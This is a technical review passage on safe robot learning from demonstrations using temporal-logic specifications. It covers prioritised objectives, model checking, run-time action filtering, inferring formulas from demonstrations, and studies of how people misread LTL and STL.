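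*LPPG-RL* (2025) also argues that when engineers imitate a priority with extreme penalty weights, they have to search for values that work and still have no guarantee that the higher-priority objective will hold. Its method adjusts each training update so that improving a lower-priority objective doesn't harm a higher one. For example, if safety improves in the direction (1, 0) and speed in the direction (−1, 1), a step towards speed would reduce safety, so the algorithm removes the conflicting part and moves in the direction (0, 1). In the paper's experiments, this approach was more stable and performed better than earlier lexicographic methods.

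*LexiSafe* (2026) applies the idea to offline learning, in which a robot learns only from recordings. It puts safety before reward within a single model and reports better safety-compliant performance than the methods it was compared with. Offline learning is close to learning from demonstration and has the same weakness, because putting safety first can't reveal a hazard that the recordings don't contain.

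### Learning priorities from choices

Someone still has to supply the ordering. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) infers both the rewards and their order from people's choices between alternatives. This method separates preference from skill much better than PeGLearn does. A driver who keeps scraping the wall can still watch two videos and choose the one without a collision. But no finite set of choices can prove that a priority is strict, because the next comparison might offer a gain large enough to change the person's mind.

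Weighted Signal Temporal Logic can accommodate different people's preferences without giving up the requirements. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes it as a version of STL whose weights reflect priorities or preferences. The scoring rules apply these weights, so in the simplest case the score for "safety and goal and speed" is the smallest of the three weighted margins. Like rescaling, a positive weight can't change a margin's sign, so margins of −0.1, 1 and 1 always give a negative score, and margins of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 always give a positive one.

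In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) learn these weights from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations. They turn the search into a standard type of optimisation problem, so they can find the best weights while keeping the safety guarantee. They tested the method on robot navigation and on real Formula 1 data. Bad preference data could still give the robot a strange driving style, but a run that violates the formula could not score higher than one that satisfies it.

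### Hierarchical shaping

Berducci and colleagues assign each requirement to one of three classes rather than learning priorities. Safety ranks first, reaching the target second, and comfort third. This is practical for tasks such as driving, which they note has more than 200 rules to consider. Engineers have to put each rule in the right class, but they don't have to compare every pair.

Their potential multiplies each requirement's score by the scores of everything above it. With one requirement in each class, it is

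Φ = s + s·t + s·t·c,

where s is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if not, and t and c measure the target and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1. A safe state with t at 0.5 and c at 0.8 has a potential of 1.9. An unsafe state has a potential of 0, even if the robot is comfortably at its target. A weighted sum couldn't do this, because its weights stay the same when the robot becomes unsafe.

But potentials cancel over a complete run, so this hierarchy guides training without changing which policy is best. The best policy depends on the base reward, which is 1 for reaching the target, and on the rule that a run ends at a safety violation, at the target or when time runs out. A policy that crashes in 5% of runs and otherwise reaches the target has a value of 0.95, while one that never crashes but runs out of time in 10% of runs has a value of 0.90. The policy that crashes is therefore better under the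 base reward, even though safety is at the top of the hierarchy.

Berducci and colleagues use a different measure to evaluate their policies. A run gets 1 for staying safe, 0.5 for reaching the target and up to 0.25 for comfort. An unsafe run can't score above 0.75, so it always ranks below a safe one. Sums rarely preserve a strict priority, but this one does because safety is scored as yes or no and is worth more than the target and comfort scores combined. Averaging over many runs makes it possible to trade safety for the other goals again. A policy that crashes in 10% of runs, scoring nothing in those and full marks in the rest, averages 1.575, while one that is always safe but never reaches the target can't average more than 1.25.

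*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) keeps the same multiplicative potential for the target and comfort, but moves safety from the reward to a constraint.

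## Checking and constraining the learned policy against a specification

When a specification is built into the reward, the robot may still violate it if doing so earns more reward overall. Engineers can instead test the finished policy against the specification, regardless of the reward that produced it.

Li, Ma and Belta (2018), in *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, used specifications only to build the reward. A Baxter robot arm had to reach three coloured disks, in a set order or in any order. Li, Ma and Belta wrote each task specification as a formula, turned it into an automaton, and rewarded the arm for getting closer to the automaton's next stage. With 50 demonstrations per task, the trained arm needed 34 to 37 steps on average. With a hand-written reward and the same demonstrations, it took 93 to 100 of the 100 steps allowed, so it mostly failed to finish.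 But the formulas contained no safety rule. Training restarted if the gripper came too close to the table, and the paper does not give the probability that the trained policy would hit it.

Zhou and Li's method, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning, tests the policy against a specification during learning. The specification is a PCTL formula that limits the probability of entering an unsafe cell.

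### Learning from the paths that fail

The method alternates between checking and learning:

1. Start with any policy that meets the limit, however useless, such as staying in the starting cell. Learn another from the demonstrations by ordinary apprenticeship learning.
2. Give the new policy and the transition probabilities to a model checker, a program that computes the chance of entering an unsafe cell.
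3. If the chance is within the limit, add the policy to a list of safe candidates. If not, collect a counterexample, which is a smallest set of failing paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
4. Find reward weights under which the demonstrator beats the safe candidates and the safe candidates beat the counterexamples.
5. Compute the best policy for those weights and go back to step 2.

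If a policy can fail along five paths, with probabilities of 9%, 7%, 5%, 3% and 1%, and the limit on the total probability of failure is 20%, the three most likely paths make up the counterexample because their probabilities add up to 21%. These paths give the learner the negative examples that the demonstrations lacked, without a robot having to crash.

Step 4 is a weighted max-margin problem. With μ for discounted feature totals, the method chooses weights ω, of length at most 1, to maximise the smallest value of

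ω · [k(μ_demonstrator − μ_safe) + (1 − k)(μ_safe′ − μ_failing)]

over all the safe candidates and counterexamples. (The two safe policies in the formula can differ.) The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between imitation and safety, and k = 1 gives Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Each unsafe policy moves k halfway towards the last value that produced a safe one, or towards 0 if none has. Each safe policy resets it to 1.

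Suppose a robot can stay parked, take a shortcut through a hazard, or take a detour around it. The demonstrator took the detour. The two features, total time near the goal and total time in the hazard, are (0, 0) for parking, (50, 2) for the shortcut and (48, 0) for the detour.

Ordinary apprenticeship learning compares the demonstrator with the parked robot, puts all the weight on the goal and picks the shortcut. The shortcut's totals are well within Zhou and Li's tolerance of 10, so the algorithm would stop there. The model checker rejects the shortcut, and k drops to 0.5. The bracket becomes (−1, −1), which penalises being near the goal, so the robot parks. Parking is safe but very different from the demonstration, so k returns to 1 and then falls through 0.75, 0.625, 0.563 and 0.531, and the robot takes the shortcut each time. At 0.516 the bracket is (0.53, −0.97), and the robot takes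 the detour.

The search ends when it finds a safe policy close enough to the demonstrator. If k can barely change any further and the policies are still unsafe, the method returns the safe candidate closest to the demonstrator.

On the grid where ordinary apprenticeship learning had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, the new method had a 19.0% chance with a limit of 20%, and a 4.2% chance with a limit of 5%. Both are lower than the demonstrator's 24.6%. The table shows some results for the two control problems. More steps are better in cart-pole, but fewer are better in mountain-car, where the car has 66 steps to reach the top.

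| Limit on violations | Cart-pole: chance of a violation | Cart-pole: steps balanced | Mountain-car: chance of a violation | Mountain-car: steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary apprenticeship learning) | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 50% | – | – | 47.2% | 55 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never arrives |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |
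| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | never arrives |

Zhou and Li call the cart-pole performance comparable down to a limit of 10%, which slightly overstates it, since the pole stays up for 18% fewer steps at that limit. At 5%, the balancing time halves. The safest policy lets the pole fall immediately, before the cart has moved off centre. A tighter limit doesn't reliably produce a safer policy. The violation rate was 9.3% under a limit of 25% but 17.2% under a limit of 20%.

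### What the guarantee needs

The method can only return a policy that has passed the check, so the result meets the limit even if the inferred reward is wrong. Zhou and Li also prove that the result is at least as close to the demonstrator as the starting policy was. This guarantee is weak when the starting policy keeps the robot parked.

The guarantee requires a safe policy to start from, a finite set of states with the unsafe ones labelled, and correct transition probabilities. Even a finite set can be too large for the method to be practical. One round took about 3 seconds on a grid with 1,024 cells and 57 seconds on one with 4,096. The MiR100's state has 20 numbers, and even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ states.

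Small errors in the transition probabilities add up over a run. Suppose the model gives a robot a 0.3% chance per step of slipping into an unsafe cell. Over 64 steps, the chance of slipping at least once is 17.5%, so the policy passes a limit of 20%. If the true chance is 0.5% per step, the risk over the run is 27.4% and the policy should have failed.

This matters for the cart-pole and mountain-car violation rates, which depend on models estimated from samples. Zhou and Li ran the policies 5,000 times in the simulator but counted only steps. If they had also counted violations in those runs, they could have estimated a 5% rate to within about 0.6 percentage points and checked whether the models were accurate.

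A per-run limit on the chance of a violation can also seem stricter than it is. A robot with a 4.2% chance of a violation on each run has a 58% chance of at least one in 20 runs.

### Adding a formula to a copied motion

A robot that only copies has no reward to correct, but a formula can still change what it learns. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a neural network that takes in the positions of the gripper and nearby objects and outputs a smooth motion. Training minimises

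imitation loss + η × constraint loss.

The imitation loss is the average squared distance from the demonstrated motion. The constraint loss measures how badly the motion breaks a formula in linear temporal logic. For a rule that a must not exceed b, the constraint loss is a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. Larger formulas combine these losses much as robustness combines margins. However, extra margin does not lower the loss, so training can focus on imitation once the motion obeys the rule. Apart from a small smoothing error, a constraint loss of zero means the motion satisfies the formula.

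In tests on two-dimensional curves, training with the formula cut the constraint loss from 0.0695 to 0.0003 for avoiding an obstacle and from 0.0272 to 0.0002 for staying within bounds. It barely reduced the loss for a speed limit, from 0.0098 to 0.0090, although Innes and Ramamoorthy write that training almost completely minimised the loss in every case.

Even a loss of zero shows only that the policy follows the rule from the starting positions used in training. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore add an adversary that searches for the small shift to each training input that most violates the rule, and they train on the shifted inputs. On 20 unseen inputs, this lowered the loss from 0.0022 to 0.0002 for the bounds and from 0.0272 to 0.0192 for the obstacle. The adversary plays the same role as Zhou and Li's counterexamples, but it searches by small adjustments and can miss a failure, whereas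 a model checker accounts for every path in its model.

The researchers also tested the method on a PR-2 robot that had to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. People steering the robot remotely kept tipping the cup too soon, so the researchers added the rule "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". The constraint loss fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038. The robot held the cup steadier. It also brought the cup to the container earlier, a way of satisfying the rule that the researchers had not expected.

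### Inferring a reward that tracks progress

Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, keep inverse reinforcement learning but extend the robot's state to include its progress on the task. Their agent moves on a 10 by 10 grid and has to visit two green cells in either order, then finish at a yellow cell, without entering a red one. They convert the formula for this task into an automaton with six stages: neither green cell visited, only one of them, only the other, both, success and failure. The agent's state is its cell plus its current stage.

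Every demonstration succeeded, but all of them started from the same cell and none entered the upper right corner. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of learning from them:

- **Demonstrations only:** the inferred weights for green and red cells both had the wrong sign, so the reward discouraged visits to green cells and encouraged visits to red ones. One feature marked the moves that appeared in the demonstrations, and following those moves explained the data without any need to understand them.
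- **Demonstrations and automaton:** the agent succeeded much more often, but the penalty for red cells was still small, and the agent did worst in the upper right.
- **Demonstrations, automaton and a bonus for satisfying the formula:** the bonus was 0.01 times the sum of the success probabilities from every starting state. The agent now succeeded with a probability of 96.2% from the worst start and 99.9% on average, and the reward explained the demonstrations almost as well as before.

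These probabilities are computed from the grid's transition model, as in Zhou and Li's check, but the method places no limit on them. Since the bonus uses a sum, many safe starts can offset a very risky one. A successor, *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), replaces the bonus with a requirement that the probability of satisfying the formula be at least some chosen value. It also allows for a robot that can't observe its full state.

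### Ruling out unsafe actions

Another approach is to keep the reward and limit the actions the robot may choose. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains two neural networks. One estimates each action's future reward, and the other estimates the lowest safety margin the robot will reach after taking that action. The robot picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated margin is positive. An automaton determines which safety rule applies at each stage, so a region can be off limits until the robot reaches its first goal.

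They tested this without demonstrations, on a simulated point, quadcopter and four-legged robot. In the nine combinations of robot and task that included a safety rule, the method succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. A comparison method subtracted 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step. It succeeded in 76% to 100% of runs when there was no safety rule and in at most 15% when there was one. A third method ended each run at the first violation, as LfD-STL does, and succeeded in under 4% of runs with safety rules. But it also failed most tasks without safety rules, so this is only weak evidence against ending runs this way.

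Predicting the lowest margin worked much better than predicting the discounted sum of future violations, with average success rates of 75.4% and 4.6% on the safety tasks. One likely reason is that discounting hides distant harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 300 steps away counts for only 5% of an immediate one, while the lowest margin is negative either way. (Manganaris and colleagues raise the safety network's own discount factor towards 1 during training.)

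They also trained a policy for a six-jointed UR5e arm to visit three points in a cabinet without touching the walls or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%, and then ran on the real arm. They prove that the method converges to a policy that never violates the rule, if such a policy exists. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and unlimited training, so it doesn't cover neural networks that control an arm. The policy can also violate the rule during the 5 million training steps.

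Automata can also help with rewards. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) uses their structure to give partial credit for progress on long tasks.

### Constraining large robot policies

Policies trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations are far too large for Zhou and Li's kind of check, so researchers have mostly fine-tuned these policies for safety or filtered their actions at run time.

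SafeVLA, a leading fine-tuning method, penalises the expected total of safety violations. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that this leaves some violations in place and can make the robot too cautious everywhere else. They train a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. If a robot is speeding towards a shelf and can no longer brake in time, the estimate should be negative even though the robot hasn't touched anything yet. Training uses only the task reward where the estimate is well above zero, and only safety everywhere else.

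Across five navigation and manipulation environments, this lowered the total safety cost by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13 on average. The safety labels come from a vision-language model that rates camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, so they can contain errors like those in learned rewards. Tayal and Nambi therefore report measured safety and don't claim a guarantee.

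*VLSA* (2025) criticises safety fine-tuning in general for treating safety as a soft objective, and instead adds a run-time constraint layer that needs no retraining. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, do this for a wide range of STL formulas. Suppose a household robot is looking for a remote control and must reach a charger within 60 steps. Before each move, the method simulates every available action, followed by a backup policy designed only to satisfy the formula. It rules out any action that would make the backup policy reach the charger too late. If the large model gives left, forward and right probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and going left would make the charger unreachable in time, the method changes the probabilities to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

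An earlier method, SafeDec, looks only one step ahead. That is enough to keep a robot out of a forbidden room, but not to ensure that it reaches its charger by a deadline. A step away from the charger breaks no rule when the robot takes it, even if it makes the deadline impossible to meet. Yüksel and Aksaray's method guarantees that the robot will satisfy the specification if the backup policy works from the start and the robot moves exactly as predicted, because the robot can then always take the backup policy's next action. They assume a static building with a known floor plan, and they tested the method only in simulation.

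Other systems give up some certainty to handle messier tasks. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language model with STL formulas. The system enforces and monitors the formulas as the robot moves, and uses them to replan when something goes wrong. It completed 80% of 49 constrained manipulation tasks safely. On a real robot, its rate of safe success was up to 45 percentage points higher than that of a similar system without specifications. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), a learned policy generates several short sequences of actions, a second model predicts what each will change, and an automaton scores the predictions. The robot then executes the sequence with the best score, which may be unsafe if the predictions are wrong.

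*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) assigns perception and reasoning about the task to a large model, and safety to a compact module. Only the compact module has to be verified. Verification finds the regions of its sensor readings where the module is certain to obey the specification. The researchers transferred a navigation policy of this kind to a physical Stretch robot without retraining it.

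### What a guarantee covers

A proof about a model of a robot does not necessarily hold for the robot itself. Wan and colleagues write that formal checks are credible only where their criteria, state estimates and assumptions about dynamics match the real task. For example, a laser scanner can miss a glass door because its beam passes through the glass. A robot proven to always keep one metre from detected obstacles could then drive into the door without contradicting the proof.

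One way to handle prediction error is conformal prediction, which Wan and colleagues describe. It runs a predictor on held-out cases with known outcomes and uses the size of the errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a robot's predicted clearance exceeded its actual clearance by more than 0.3 metres in only 5% of held-out runs. If the predicted clearance on a new run is 1.5 metres, the actual clearance is at least 1.2 metres, with about 95% confidence. The margin covers errors from both sensing and dynamics, but only if new runs resemble the held-out ones, so it won't cover a glass door if none of the held-out runs had one.

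Checking at run time helps with errors in the dynamics model because the robot starts each new prediction from its actual position. A wheel that slips a little on every step therefore affects a run-time check less than a 64-step forecast made in advance. The robot still has to sense its position and the obstacles correctly, and a correction may come too late to prevent a violation.

Engineers can also test the finished policy on the real robot, without a transition model. If it completes 299 independent runs without a violation, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1% under the conditions they tested. However, the test runs themselves could hurt someone, and the bound doesn't apply to buildings where the robot wasn't tested.

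I think the objection is right about what the proofs establish, but it's a poor reason to do without them. An inferred reward also depends on a model and on sensors, and there is usually no number in it to test. With Zhou and Li's method, an engineer who doubts the slip probability can change it and rerun the check in seconds on a small model, without collecting new demonstrations. But rerunning the check won't reveal a hazard that the formula leaves out.

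## Where specifications come from, and how they can be wrong

Whether a formula leaves out a hazard depends largely on who or what wrote it. Engineers who knew the task wrote most of the formulas so far. An engineer can also infer a formula from demonstrations, or have a language model translate ordinary instructions into one. Each source is prone to different errors.

### Inferring a formula instead of a reward

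In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018) look for the formula that best explains what a demonstrator did. Their robot moves on a small grid and already has a formula that requires it to recharge without touching lava. From five demonstrations, it must learn that if it steps in water, it has to visit a drying tile before it recharges. The new rule requires memory because the robot may use a charging tile only when it is dry.

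They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the unknown formula in some fraction p of runs and otherwise acts as randomly as possible, much as in maximum entropy IRL. Let q be the chance that a robot moving at random would satisfy the formula. After n demonstrations, the formula's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the evidence, is roughly proportional to

exp(n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))])

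if p is at least q, and is zero otherwise. In practice, p is the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the formula. If they all do, the expression simplifies to (1/q)ⁿ. A formula therefore scores well if the demonstrators keep to it and random behaviour rarely would.

The method can tolerate a demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose random runs satisfy a formula 10% of the time. With five demonstrations, the formula scores 100,000 if all five satisfy it and about 910 if one violates it. Even 910 is well above 32, the score of a formula that all five demonstrations satisfy but that half of all random runs also satisfy.

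Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues searched 930 candidate formulas, built from a small grammar, in about 95 seconds. The search selected exactly the intended rule: after touching water, the robot must visit a drying tile before it reaches a charger.

The robot can then join this rule to its old one with "and". Rewards are harder to combine. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that adding them can produce very different behaviour depending on their scales and the discount factor. Suppose one reward gives 10 for recharging, another subtracts 5 for recharging wet, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot that wades through water and recharges on its third move earns 0.9² × (10 − 5), or 4.05. One that dries off first and recharges on its tenth move earns 0.9⁹ × 10, or 3.87. So the robot earns more by recharging wet, although each reward was reasonable on its own. If the two rules are joined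 with "and" instead, the wet run fails the joint specification, however quick it is.

Their example of a bug comes from reusing a reward on a changed map, not from adding two rewards. They used maximum entropy IRL to infer a reward for recharging while avoiding lava, and with γ at 0.69 the best route avoided it. When they removed one charging tile from the map, the best route under the same reward went through the lava. A formula that forbids lava would still forbid it after the change. But in this experiment the engineers had written the lava rule, and the robot inferred only the rule about drying off.

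### What safe examples leave open

Many rewards and many formulas fit the same safe demonstrations. Every recorded demonstration satisfies both "anything is allowed" and "follow one of the recorded paths". The table shows how the posterior ranks some candidate formulas after five demonstrations that satisfy them all. The figures for random behaviour are invented.

| Formula | Chance that random moves satisfy it | Score after five demonstrations |
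|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 100% | 1 |
| Never touch lava | 50% | 32 |
| Recharge, and never touch lava | 10% | 100,000 |
| Follow one of the five recorded paths | 0.001% | 10²⁵ |

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove the general pattern. If several formulas accept the same demonstrations and each allows everything the one before it allows, the strictest scores highest. Their method avoids the last row of the table only because the grammar, which a person chose, cannot express it. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) note that earlier methods, including one by Shah and colleagues from 2018, narrow the choice further by searching only among templates fixed in advance.

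A preference for strict specifications is fairly safe for simple prohibitions. The grammar includes the candidate "be wet before entering lava", which every demonstration satisfies because no demonstrator enters lava. Even if the lava rule hadn't been built in, the method would have preferred "never touch lava" because it is stricter.

Preferring stricter formulas also turns habits into rules. Suppose the demonstrator drives straight to the packing station from the west, and that random driving reaches the station 10% of the time and reaches it without crossing the door square 8% of the time. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds of "reach the station and avoid the door" over "reach the station" by 1.25, so twenty demonstrations multiply them by about 87. Repeating the same trip could never separate the two corresponding rewards. It separates the formulas only because the method assumes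 that the demonstrator picks at random among all the runs that satisfy the formula. Someone who just takes the shortest route also avoids every harmless square off that route, and the method would infer bans on those squares just as readily.

A demonstration can also count as evidence for a conditional rule when the condition never arises. A demonstrator who never touches water satisfies the rule "if you get wet, dry off" without showing anything about drying. This demonstration raises the rule's posterior probability exactly as much as one in which the demonstrator gets wet and then dries off.

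Watanabe and colleagues used the same five demonstrations to learn an automaton rather than a formula, and encountered both extremes. Their program writes each demonstration as a sequence of events, such as "water, carpet, charger", and combines the sequences into a tree. It then merges similar branches until it has a small automaton that still accepts every demonstration. A setting called α controls how readily it merges them.

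With α at 0.4, the automaton took less than a hundredth of a second to learn. It required the robot to reach a charger and to visit the drying carpet if it got wet. But it also required the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration that used the carpet happened to do so. With α at 4, the automaton required only that the robot reach a charger, with no safety requirement. Watanabe and colleagues call how to choose α an open problem.

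Their solution is to have an engineer supply a safety formula. The program merges two branches only if both have made the same progress through the formula's own automaton. They prove that if none of the demonstrations violates the formula, the resulting automaton accepts no run that violates it. With this restriction, even setting α to 4 gave a small automaton that included both the task and the safety rule. The method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations, one of which took three times as many actions as the best ones.

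Watanabe and colleagues explain that the safety formula in their method stands in for a potentially infinite set of negative demonstrations and rules out the trivial specification that accepts everything. So the safety requirement does not come from the demonstrations, which supply the rest of the task and the demonstrator's preferences about how to do it.

### Getting negative examples without accidents

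Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, have the robot generate its own bad examples. (The name is short for inverse logic-constraint learning.) Their method assumes that engineers know the task's reward but not the rule that the demonstrators were following. It alternates between two steps:

1. Search for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the robot's earlier runs violate. The search combines and mutates formulas at random, keeps the best ones and penalises long ones.
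2. Train a new policy to maximise the task reward while obeying that formula, and add its runs to the collection.

After four or five rounds, the method keeps the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrators.

The idea is that a good demonstrator gives up reward only when a rule requires it. If the demonstrations start south of the packing station, a robot that maximises reward drives over the door square while the demonstrators go around it, so a ban on that square explains the difference. If they all start in the west, neither the robot nor the demonstrators go near the door. Adding the ban would then make the formula longer without rejecting any more runs, so nothing in the search favours including it. While the posterior of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tends to forbid too much, this method can miss any rule that the training situations don't test.

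Cho and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. The table shows, for one learned formula per task, how often runs that satisfied the formula still broke the true rule.

| Task | True rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
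| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and don't touch elsewhere | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at set stages | 11.2% |

These are good results for a search without templates. In the first task, the true rule keeps the robot 0.2 from red regions and the learned formula keeps it 0.205 away. But you can find a flaw in the second task's formula by reading it. The formula has the form "(something about green and blue) until red". An "until" formula holds immediately if its second part is already true, so a robot that starts in the red region satisfies the formula without visiting green or blue.

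The policies trained on the learned formulas did worse than the table suggests. When Cho and colleagues moved the peg task to holes at new angles, the robot broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs. The average violation was small, and they attribute the high rate partly to counting even one brief lapse as a violation and partly to a training method that softens the constraint. The competing methods broke the true rules in more than 85.9% of runs in the new environments, except for one that did better at wiping but often got stuck at the start. All the methods received measurements relevant to the true rule, such as the distance to each coloured region. A robot without a measurement for a hazard couldn't learn a rule about it this way.

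Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, get negative examples by asking for them. Their program keeps a list of every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It picks two, constructs a run that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks a teacher whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. In the warehouse, the program could describe a run over the door square without a robot having to drive there, and a single "no" would settle a question that a hundred good demonstrations from the west leave open.

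The tests covered 36 target formulas, 16 of them in standard simulated environments such as a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger. When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target every time. It needed 16.2 labelled runs on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 in the simulated environments. Each average includes ten random runs labelled at the start. These numbers are small given that there were sometimes more than five million candidates.

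The teacher was a program that never made mistakes, but a human teacher would make some. The method permanently discards any formula that disagrees with a label, so one wrong label is enough to eliminate the correct formula. A person who mislabels 5% of runs has a 56% chance of making at least one mistake in 16 labels. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels to future work. They also assume that the size of the target formula is known to within one symbol.

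A formula that is right in one environment can also be wrong in another. In the taxi world, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, then deliver" accept the same possible runs, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't collected. No question about that world can distinguish the two formulas. If engineers reuse the shorter one for a robot that can drive to the delivery point empty and register a delivery, the formula will accept runs that the user would reject. This is the same bug as the one with the missing charging tile, except that it comes from a formula instead of a reward.

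### How well people write and read formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) report that two of them attended a talk on using linear temporal logic (LTL) in robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then tested how well people understand LTL. The table shows how often three groups made mistakes when translating single sentences into LTL and short formulas into English.

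| Group | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students from a later year, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing a formula is much harder than reading one, and engineers must write one to give a robot a specification. The researchers' 28% is the most worrying figure, because they mostly worked in formal methods and the questions were far simpler than a real robot's requirements. But each researcher answered only two writing questions, so the figure is rough.

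Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in writing. Suppose an engineer wants "whenever a person is near, the robot is stopped" and writes

person near → stopped

without an "always" in front. In LTL, this applies only to the first moment of the run. If nobody is near when the robot starts, it has satisfied the formula for good and can do what it likes afterwards.

Many people also forget that "A until B" requires B to happen at some point. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 in the later group made this mistake when reading formulas. If an engineer writes "stay out of the aisle until the workers have left" and the workers never leave, a robot that waits outside all day fails the specification.

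Some formulas are easy to misread because they mean something different on runs that end. "Always eventually at the charger" requires repeated visits on an endless run, but on a run that ends, it only requires the robot to be at the charger at the last moment. Researchers often use finite-run versions of LTL for robots, and *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports mistakes even among experts.

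Published specifications contain such mistakes too. Watanabe and colleagues had a robot arm pour three liquors into a shaker, with the safety requirement that the third must never go in before the other two. Their printed formula requires only that neither of the others goes in at the step right after the third. A robot could satisfy it by pouring the third liquor first, waiting a step and then pouring the others, though the real arm used the right order.

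A safety engineer reviewing a specification has to translate it and also judge whether every run that satisfies it is acceptable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this judgment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a grid version of capture the flag, each with an STL specification for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether the specification was impossible to meet or allowed blue to lose.

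Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so they would have done slightly better by answering "valid" to every question.

Participants also tended to err in the dangerous direction. They usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan, when they need to rule out every losing one. Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy a little, but the experts were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

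During the test, each participant saw some specifications as formulas, some in English with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem.

Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate for real engineers, who would know their robot and have more at stake. But the study's opponents were stationary and its formulas were short, which should have made the task easier than a real review. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), reports that validation remains difficult even when people show their work.

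Researchers often give readability as a reason to use temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim in some form, and none of them had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

### Translating instructions with a language model

If writing formulas is the hard part, a language model could translate a user's requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", into a formula. Roy and Huang include this step in their design, but they assume that the translation is correct and don't evaluate it. They cite a 2026 evaluation of language models on this task by Danso and colleagues, titled *Syntax is easy, semantics is hard*. Errors in meaning are worse for safety than errors in syntax, because software rejects a formula with a missing bracket but accepts a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. The robot then follows that formula, and any proof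 about its policy applies to the wrong requirement.

Some of Roy and Huang's experiments show what a wrong translation can do, whoever made it. Their program can use a translated requirement to filter its search, first considering only formulas that agree with the requirement on a set of short runs. When they deliberately gave it requirements that were wrong but close to correct, it found the target formula in only 58 of 100 tests, compared with all 100 when it had no requirement. The labels didn't correct the error because the program widens its search only when no formula in the filtered set fits them, and a wrong formula often did. At least one of these failures was trivial, since the returned formula differed from the target only on a run with no steps.

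Correct requirements saved only about two questions per target, which is too little to justify the risk of a wrong requirement in a safety rule. Roy and Huang also tried cruder hints, such as "something required is missing". When the program used wrong hints as a filter, it found the target in 74 of 100 tests with unrestricted runs and in 43 of 80 in the simulated environments. When it used them only to choose which candidates to compare first, and still compared every candidate, they did no harm. A cautious design would therefore use a language model's translation only to order the candidates, and would use the labelled runs to select the specification.

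Even a perfect translator can't remove ambiguity from an instruction. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that the blue light is on now or later. Some students wrote a formula that requires the light to go from off to on, which the researchers counted as a reasonable reading. "The brake will engage before the arm moves" has the same two readings, which differ when the brake is already on.

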